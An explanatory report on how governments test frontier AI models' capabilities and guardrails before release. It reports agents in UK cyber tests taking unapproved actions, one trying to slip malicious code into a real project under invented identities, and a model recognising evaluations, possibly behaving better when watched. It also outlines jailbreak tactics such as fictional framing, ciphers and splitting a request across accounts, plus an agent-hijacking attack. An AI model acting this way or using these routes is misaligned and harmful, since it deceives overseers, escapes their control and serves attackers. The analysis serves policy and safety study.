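# Guardrails and human feedback as criteria in government evaluations of frontier AI models

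## What governments test before a frontier model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, several governments have assigned public bodies to examine these models, and some of those bodies get access to them before release.

Governments run two kinds of tests on frontier models. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, such as break into a company's network or help a novice make a pathogen. A guardrail evaluation tests how well the system that customers get prevents harmful use. A guardrail is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, and official documents often call it a "safeguard". Either kind of test counts as a pre-deployment evaluation if it happens before the public release. American officials have mostly described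 capability evaluations, often on versions of a model with the guardrails turned down, so news that the US government has tested a model doesn't show that its guardrails work.

### The evaluating bodies

| Body | What it looks at | Is taking part voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Capabilities that threaten national security, above all in cyber attack and biological and chemical weapons; foreign models too | Yes, by agreement with each developer |
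| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Advanced cyber capability, on a classified benchmark | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; autonomous action; effects on people and society; the strength of guardrails | Yes, by agreement with each developer |
| EU AI Office | Whether developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | No |
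| Cyberspace Administration of China | Whether AI services open to the Chinese public keep listed kinds of content out of their answers | No |

The overlap is partial, and any one government may not ask for everything in the middle column. China's regulator focuses most on harmful-content controls, the rules or filters that keep listed kinds of content out of a model's output. Its list extends well beyond weapons to include political content.

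The two American bodies divide the evaluations by whether they are classified. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads the unclassified ones, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That title uses CAISI's newest name, which follows an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI's agreements with developers predate the change and use the older name.

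Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the classified side of testing to the NSA. The NSA's director decides whether a model's cyber capability exceeds a secret threshold, and a model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Very little is publicly known about how this works in practice. A White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies.

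CAISI used to be the more open of the two, but that may have changed. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. AP also says, based on two former officials who would not be named, that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is short of money, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

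### A short history

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, the British government asked developers to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) listed nine practices without requiring any of them. Both the United Kingdom and the United States founded an AI Safety Institute that year. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American testing agreements in 2024, which covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree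 to let US government test AI models* judged that its core work stayed largely the same. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, so all five large American developers then had one. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the administration announced on 3 August that it had settled the details of the cyber tests. It is unclear whether the American scheme will stay voluntary, because two members of Congress introduced a bill on 10 November that would oblige developers to submit covered models to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

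### From training to release

Suppose an American company is building a new model. It first trains the model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which gives the model most of its knowledge, including the dangerous parts. It then adjusts the model's behavior using worked examples and ratings of its answers. Government testers could get involved even at this stage. Under the executive order, a developer can ask officials whether a model still in development counts as covered, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* proposed testing whenever a model in training outperforms the best earlier systems on general benchmarks.

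Governments more often test through early access to a finished or nearly finished model. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The executive order provides for up to 30 days of government access to covered models. This period ends at the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that get the model before everyone else. News reports, such as O'Brien's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, tend to count the 30 days back from the later public release.

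How much testing fits into such a window? The AI Security Institute described three tiers, in an account it wrote before its change of name:

- Light tests are automated. They cover many subjects in a few days, and with checking and reporting the whole exercise takes one or two weeks.
- Standard tests follow if the light ones suggest a relevant jump in capability. Staff spend one or two weeks devising new attacks and looking closely at individual successes and failures.
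- Elevated tests take several weeks. Specialists try at length to get harmful help out of the model (this is expert red-teaming), and there may be an experiment that compares people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search.

A model that triggered all three tiers in turn could easily need more than the 30 days the American order allows. The institute also called the tiers its ideal end state, so actual tests may well be less thorough.

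The developer then receives the findings, which might include specific attacks to defend against or subjects on which the model complied with openly harmful requests. The findings do not certify that the model is safe. The British institute considered the science too immature for any outside tester to do that.

Release comes next, often in stages, and in both countries the decision formally belongs to the developer. In June 2026, however, the American government had considerable say over two releases. OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the administration, at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it had permission to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after a government directive led it to take the model offline, as O'Brien reported.

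British access also depended on Washington. In September, press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had finished their own review. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported the reversal in October. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about that.

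CAISI's agreements provide for testing after release, and the AI Security Institute named several events that should prompt a new round: a major update, a new tool such as web search, or outsiders finding a new way around the guardrails. The last can happen without the developer changing anything, which is one reason a good result before release becomes outdated.

### The layers of guardrails

If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent from chemicals he can buy, the developer can use several guardrails to try to stop him. Each guardrail works on different information.

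The innermost guardrail is in the model itself. During training, the developer teaches the model to decline requests like this, which is called a refusal. The model will usually refuse the nerve-agent question, so the user disguises it. He says he is writing a thriller, poses as a weapons inspector, or buries the question in long, confusing instructions. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, so someone who has found it for one nerve agent can reuse it for another.

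Safety classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. If a user asks for a nerve agent recipe as part of a thriller, a classifier on the input might catch the request because the text still asks for a synthesis route. It could miss the same request in a cipher or an obscure language. A classifier on the output has an advantage because it checks the answer, and a nerve agent recipe looks much the same however the user asked for it. But if the user asks for one reaction step at a time, each answer may look like ordinary chemistry, and both classifiers may let it through.

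Account checks screen the person rather than the text. The developer can verify identities, shut out people it has already banned, and keep the least restricted version of a model for vetted customers. The limited release of Mythos 5 in June was the strictest form of account check. Such a check would keep an anonymous user who wanted the nerve-agent recipe from reaching the least restricted version, but it would not stop someone with a stolen login or a vetted employee with bad intentions.

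The last layer is monitoring for misuse, in which the developer looks for patterns across many conversations. It has the best chance of catching a user who splits a request for a harmful recipe into a dozen innocent-looking questions over a week. But the user may already have the answers by the time an analyst sees the pattern and closes the account.

The layers also refuse or block harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a system might turn away a toxicologist who asks which antidote works against a nerve agent, because her question uses many of the same words as a poisoner's. Developers can make a classifier stricter, but it will then usually block more requests like hers.

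All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the right hardware can run a copy without the classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Only the refusal training remains, and further training can weaken or remove it. CAISI has assessed at least one model with published weights, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

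Stacking layers of safeguards makes an attack harder, though perhaps less so than one would hope. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026. The investigators met refusals, removed answers and account suspensions, but still got usable attack information from each chatbot in under 12 hours.

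### Two meanings of "human feedback"

People use the phrase "human feedback" for two things that happen at different times and involve different people.

Training on human feedback adjusts a model using people's ratings of its answers. Usually, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the main model so that the second model scores its answers higher. If raters prefer a refusal to a nerve-agent recipe, the main model becomes more likely to refuse. If they also mark down a refusal to answer a toxicologist's legitimate question, it learns something about when not to refuse. Much of refusal training works this way, so the result depends on who the raters are and what the developer told them to reward.

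Post-deployment feedback consists of the complaints, user ratings, vulnerability reports and misuse findings that reach a developer after release. In 2023, the UK government listed a clear channel for outsiders to report jailbreaks as one possible practice, without prescribing it, and compared it to the bug bounties that software companies pay for reports of security flaws. A feedback loop is the full cycle from a report through diagnosis and repair to a check that the repair worked. For example, if a researcher reports a phrasing that gets the nerve-agent recipe past every layer, someone at the company has to work out which layers failed and why, retrain or replace them, and then try the same attack again, preferably with variations.

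Ratings used in training and reports from outside can overlap, because a developer may use users' thumbs-down ratings in the next round of training. But a government would want different evidence for each. To judge the training ratings, it would want to see the raters' instructions and some measure of how the model's refusals changed. For outside reports, it would want dates and the result of the retest.

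## When a guardrail criterion is binding

Whether a developer has to give a government any of this evidence depends on the country. It also depends on what "required" means, because people use the word for four different arrangements:

- A legal condition of release: the developer may not release the model until it has met the criterion.
- A legal duty without prior approval: the developer can release the model whenever it likes, but it breaks the law if it hasn't met the criterion, and a regulator can penalise it afterwards.
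- A term of a voluntary agreement: the developer has promised to do something and can withdraw, usually at no legal cost.
- Pressure backed by other powers: no rule obliges the developer to meet the criterion, but officials could use some other power, such as an export control, against a developer that refuses.

| Regime | What "required" means there | Who applies it | Are guardrails among the criteria? | What is public |
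|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's content standard | Legal condition of release | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, with numerical pass marks | The pass marks |
| EU AI Act | Legal duty without prior approval | EU AI Office | Yes, as a way to reduce serious risks | The law and its code of practice; developers' full reports go to the AI Office |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Term of a voluntary agreement, with pressure behind it | NSA | Not in the order; unknown for the framework | The order |
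| CAISI agreements | Term of a voluntary agreement | CAISI | No known pass mark | Announcements and some findings |
| UK AISI testing | Term of a voluntary agreement | UK AISI | Yes, but release doesn't depend on the result | Some findings |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". Roughly, these are models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model doesn't pose such risks.

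Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as a malicious user might. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Guardrails fall under the duty to reduce risks, but Article 55 does not list any. A developer worried about nerve-agent recipes could use refusal training, use a classifier, or remove the relevant chemistry from the training data. The regulator would judge whether the risk had fallen far enough.

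The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter calls for mitigations that withstand jailbreaks and further training by attackers, given how the developer plans to release the model. Examples include filtering training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. The code also calls for continued monitoring after release, and suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties. It sets no target refusal rate or maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Each developer defines the level of risk it will accept and reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

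Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet all the duties in Article 55 of the Act and show by some other means that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can now demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, through the developer's ordinary interface or with access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk, and can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

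A developer never needs the AI Office's permission to release a model. It could therefore release a model with a weak classifier to European customers without breaking any procedural rule, and would face consequences only if the AI Office later found the mitigation inadequate.

### Executive Order 14409

The American order has no comparable force over developers. It instructs federal agencies but only makes developers an offer. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) 60 days to work out the details.

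Section 3(a) covers the classified cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director applies the threshold in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that a company may not know beforehand whether its model will count, because officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The firm also called it significant that the role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

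Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework, which includes the early check on whether a model is covered and the government's access for up to 30 days. The framework also lets developers help officials choose the trusted partners. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which the order leaves to the framework.

These protections matter greatly to a company handing over an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Yet under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If a model leaked from a federal computer, the developer could not sue under the order and would need a separate contract.

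Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause gives up little power that the president had. According to the legal journal Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new law or some existing statutory power, and the order invokes no such power.

Some observers still see the order as a step towards compulsory rules. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described the benchmark as scaffolding for a mandatory regime, because such a regime would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. Ropes & Gray expected a slower, less formal change, in which the framework could become the expected standard of care if most large developers take part. A company that stayed out might then face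 informal pressure or damage to its reputation.

Everything in section 3 depends on cyber capability. The order sets no guardrail criterion for developers to meet, and the words "guardrail", "safeguard", "refusal" and "feedback" appear nowhere in it. Under its test, a model that is very good at breaking into networks could be covered even if it has excellent guardrails, while a model that is mediocre at hacking probably wouldn't be, even if it refuses no requests. NSA staff could still test the guardrails during their 30 days, and the Congressional Research Service thought that participating companies might face more probing questions about their red-teaming results.

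### The unpublished framework

Any guardrail criteria the American government has written down for covered models are most likely in the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those three had already commented on a draft.

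The little that is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who had heard about White House meetings the next day. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. It reportedly excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. If that is right, the framework leaves out the models with the weakest guardrails. It also seems to add conditions to the order's test, which mentions only cyber capability.

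The framework's text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question directly affected British testers after the White House's request in September to keep new models from them.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has tried to get the text through the courts. It requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it blacked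 out and learned little more than that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government withheld everything in that too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a little-known site that summarises the government's letter and the index that went with it. The index describes 30 records, 60 pages in all, without disclosing their contents:

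- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offered as its record of the framework's legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners that could use a covered model before release.

A seven-page document that has to cover confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property and trusted partners probably has little room for detailed guardrail tests, though it could refer to other documents. Officials were already clearing trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The first of those messages went out the day before OpenAI confirmed that it would limit GPT-5.6 to customers vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) dates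 that confirmation to 26 June. Officials therefore seem to have begun choosing early customers before the terms were written down.

The government's legal grounds for withholding the framework also seem inconsistent with what it said in August. The order makes the benchmark and threshold classified but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that officials weren't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. By October the government was withholding the framework under the exemption for national security, which applies only to classified information. Perhaps parts of it were classified all along, or someone classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemption applies.

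### Should the framework be secret?

The government argues that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security". It also says the names of trusted partners come from customer lists that the companies gave it in confidence. The national security argument is easy to accept for the benchmark, because if the NSA published its test tasks, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and stay just under the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which kinds of attack worry the Americans most. Companies might also be slower to hand over unreleased models if they expected a lawsuit to reveal the details.

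Protect Democracy doesn't object to testing, and Allen calls for rigorous testing of frontier models. He objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or the public. He adds that this administration has rewarded and punished particular companies before. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead counsel, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption, and also mistakes that more openness could prevent. If outside specialists could read the criteria, they might notice, for example, that a test measured only whether a model refuses plainly worded requests and would miss any jailbreak.

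Secrecy might also favour large companies. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that the big companies got. A small company that hopes to build a covered model in a year's time can't design its guardrails to suit terms it hasn't seen. Ropes & Gray observed that federal standards usually go through public comment, but the classified criteria won't.

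The case for keeping the test questions secret is much stronger than the case for keeping the terms secret. Examiners publish a syllabus without revealing the exam questions. The government could likewise disclose whether it considers guardrails, what kind of evidence a developer should provide and how long a reply takes, without revealing any benchmark tasks. In its letter, the government asserts that no part of any record can be separated out and released. That is hard to believe of all seven pages, although a court that can read them may disagree.

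### The CAISI agreements

The agreements between CAISI and the five large American developers are unrelated to the covered-model threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two 2024 agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

CAISI's evaluations have little legal force. The industry site Tech Jacks Solutions reported that CAISI has no legal power to delay or block a model or to disclose what its evaluations find, and that businesses buying the models don't receive the findings. If CAISI's staff found a jailbreak that defeated every layer of a model's guardrails, they could explain it to the developer and urge a repair, but the developer could still release the model without fixing it.

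The developer might also hesitate because CAISI's findings can reach officials who do have such powers. Even if taking part in the tests may be voluntary, the developer can't opt out of the consequences of a bad result. AP reported that the White House asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, which suggests a possible route for the findings.

The White House Accord that six companies signed in September is a similar voluntary promise, as described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories have since agreed to dates for some of its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

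Congress could make review a legal condition of release. The bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reported.

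This bill, too, is mainly about capability. But the NSA could presumably recommend that a developer strengthen a model's classifier before release, and the developer would then have to do it. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. The bill is with two House committees.

### The British debate

Britain is also choosing between voluntary and mandatory testing. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but he defended the voluntary system and noted that UK AISI was already getting recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the government had not committed to a mandatory scheme.

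The same article said that some alarming results from UK AISI's own tests might support the case for a statute. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran 122 cyber tests on agents, which are models that can use tools and act on their own. In ten tests, agents took 19 actions that nobody had approved, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win over one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

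These results make a weaker case for a statute than they might seem to. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to test the models' full capabilities. The runs therefore provide little evidence about the guardrails customers get. A law that required more testing might also lead to more runs like these. The incidents are a better argument for rules on how testers contain a model, and those rules would have to apply to government testers too.

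The White House's request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from British testers is, if anything, a stronger argument for mandatory testing. Under a voluntary system, British officials could only ask for access to be restored. If Parliament made testing a condition of release in Britain, a developer would have a commercial reason to resist a request like the White House's, or to seek an exception. It could also release the model late in Britain, or not at all, which would hurt British businesses.

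Parliament would also have to decide what developers must submit. eWeek asked whether a test should cover only the base model or the whole agent, with its tools, credentials and network access. The choice matters just as much for guardrails, because a law that covered only the base model would test refusal training and miss all the other layers.

### When refusal risks an export control

Suppose American officials ask a developer to strengthen its cyber classifier before it releases a new model. Neither the order nor any agreement the developer has signed obliges it to comply. But the developer remembers that in June the government used an export control against Anthropic's Fable 5. Is the stronger classifier required?

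Several critics would call the framework binding. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up involuntary preapproval, and cited the loss of public access to Fable and the limited release of GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise considered the framework "voluntary" in name only. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which the administration intervenes with one company at a time and never spells out the rules.

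A guardrail criterion is still not legally binding. A developer that refused to meet it and released the model anyway would not have broken any guardrail rule. If the government then imposed an export control, the developer would break the law only by violating that control. This would matter if the developer went to court. Just Security expected judges to block any permit system without a plausible statutory basis. Export controls are authorized by statute, so the developer would have to show that this particular decision was unlawful, which could be much harder than challenging an overt licensing scheme.

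The critics are still right that a company can be legally free to refuse a criterion and yet unable to do so in practice. However, a national government has some power over every large company, so if that power alone made a criterion binding, any polite request could count as a requirement. A reasonable test would treat such a criterion as binding only if officials have a power they could actually use against the release and there is some evidence, such as a public threat or an earlier case, that they would use it over that criterion.

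The stronger cyber classifier probably passes the test, since the government has already used an export control over fears about a model's security. A request to reduce over-refusal, or to set up a better channel for users' complaints, would fail the second part of the test, since no official is known to have threatened a developer over either. The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify because OpenAI limited the release under pressure, but it is unclear what would have happened if it had refused.

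Both cases date from June and the framework from the end of July, so neither shows what happens to a company that declines to join it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how actions like the one against Anthropic affect companies' willingness to comply. Such actions may well make companies more cooperative. But a developer can only guess from Anthropic's case how strong its classifier has to be, and the government could set a different threshold next time.

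## Testing what a model can do and testing what its guardrails stop

A developer needs a strong classifier only if the model it protects can do something dangerous, so government testers usually start by measuring what the model can do. Guardrails interfere with this measurement because a model that refuses to write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) gets the same score as a model that can't write one.

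Refusals made it hard for OpenAI to measure what GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, knew about biology. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI uses 80%, the consensus score of human experts, as a warning line. Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many of the questions fully. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the score rose to 90% when all of those were counted as correct, so Astra's real knowledge could be on either side of the line. For the most dangerous areas of biology, OpenAI avoids this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model.

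Developers give CAISI versions of their models with guardrails reduced or removed for much the same reason. NIST has confirmed that they do this "frequently", and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI wants to understand the models' unmitigated capabilities. Results from a model without guardrails also stay useful for longer, because officials will already have some idea of what an attacker could get if the developer loosens a classifier, someone finds a jailbreak, or a thief copies the weights.

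CyberScoop reported that UK AISI also normally switches off the developers' classifiers for its cyber tests, and that it did so for the July runs in which agents took unapproved actions.

In a guardrail evaluation, testers leave the guardrails on and try to get harmful help anyway. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI tested the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and separately examined its cyber guardrails. In the capability tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts.

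CAISI has tested at least one released product too. In July 2025 its staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computers the agent was using. CAISI was testing whether an outsider could turn the product against its user, not whether it would refuse a malicious user. This required the real product, because a model on its own lacks the product's protections against such attacks.

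### One task, tested both ways

OpenAI has used ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, to test both what a model can do and what its guardrails stop. The benchmark covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the patch that fixed it and the usual debugging tools, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It has five attempts, and gets full marks if any of them lets it run code of its choice.

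In the capability test, Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A perfect score implies that no guardrail blocked its work. The result is good evidence that Astra can write this kind of exploit, but weaker evidence about flaws it hasn't seen before, because OpenAI suspects the model remembered some of the answers. On one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, recalled a different V8 flaw and exploited that instead. The test also didn't use a complete browser, and it doesn't measure what an ordinary customer could get Astra to do.

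OpenAI's testers then ran ExploitBench on the model with its guardrails in place, using jailbreaks that people had reported before. Neither these jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit. The testers also searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got the model to help with writing exploits, and OpenAI responded with further mitigations. An official who saw only the results with guardrails in place couldn't tell whether Astra was a dangerous model with good guardrails or a model that was bad at hacking.

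OpenAI also tested Astra without any jailbreak. With its normal guardrails, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are used to demonstrate that a flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, a looser setting for approved security work, it completed 92%. The model was the same in both cases, so the guardrails account for almost all of the difference.

OpenAI chose these tasks to check whether the guardrails were obstructing useful defensive work. Companies write proof-of-concept exploits to decide which flaws to fix first. A government that gave OpenAI credit for the low 2.4% figure would partly be rewarding over-refusal.

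### The argument for counting guardrails

Suppose that a government has both sets of results and wants to know whether the guardrails make a dangerous model acceptable to release. UK AISI has published an example of how a developer could argue this in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Developers don't have to submit one to the institute. An argument of this kind needs roughly five premises:

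1. The bare model could cause serious harm.
2. The guardrails keep most attackers from using that capability.
3. The guardrail tests resemble real attacks.
4. The developer releases the same guardrails that the testers examined.
5. Nobody can strip the guardrails out.

Guardrails hardly matter to the decision unless the model can do serious harm. If it can, the government should believe all the other premises before it treats the product with guardrails as much safer than the model without them.

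The best public evidence that a model without guardrails could cause serious harm comes from Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated company network. Its builders left no deliberate way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in all 11 runs it finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168.

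The simulation may have been too easy. It had no security staff watching for intruders, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the router settings also put the models further inside the network than the institute intended. However, the models had no human help, and the institute expects they can do more than it observed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

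Tests on real software are more convincing. OpenAI's experts had Astra work on a widely used browser in a laboratory, and it produced a working exploit after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but a model can do serious harm without defeating the best-defended targets.

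Two findings seem at first to weaken the claim that guardrails keep most attackers out. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a way past the guardrails of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Some requests also get through without a clever jailbreak. The biosecurity group SecureBio sent the guarded version of Astra a set of requests it should refuse, and it refused 83% of them. It gave some kind of answer to the rest, about one in six, though not necessarily a dangerous one.

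A guardrail can be worth having even if some people get past it. UK AISI's staff needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak for the later models, compared with minutes for the earlier ones, and many would-be attackers have less skill or patience. OpenAI also argues that one leaked answer isn't much use to someone making a biological weapon, who would need help with one problem after another. Each new question gives the guardrails another chance to catch them. That argument seems weaker for cyber attacks, where a single good exploit can work against thousands of computers. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can also post it online, where other attackers can use it without the skill to find one themselves.

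Tests differ from real attacks. Testers usually have a deadline, while a criminal can take months and split the work across several accounts so that each piece looks harmless. But testers can also have information that an outside attacker lacks. OpenAI hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks and let them see which layer had blocked each attempt. None of the four found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

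Extra information may make up for lack of time, but it doesn't help if the model behaves better during tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found that Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not strong evidence either way. Apollo was looking for deception rather than jailbreaks, but a model that recognizes a test could also refuse more often during one.

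Testers may also examine guardrails that most customers never encounter, because developers often sell one model with several sets of guardrails. Daybreak Blue is one example, and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two products built on the same model. OpenAI's system for catching unauthorized actions by GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't cover one of the interfaces it sells to programmers. Guardrails also change over time. While preparing Astra, OpenAI found that its resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and adjusted what the model refuses, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A government that tested the model before the adjustment would have been evaluating different guardrails.

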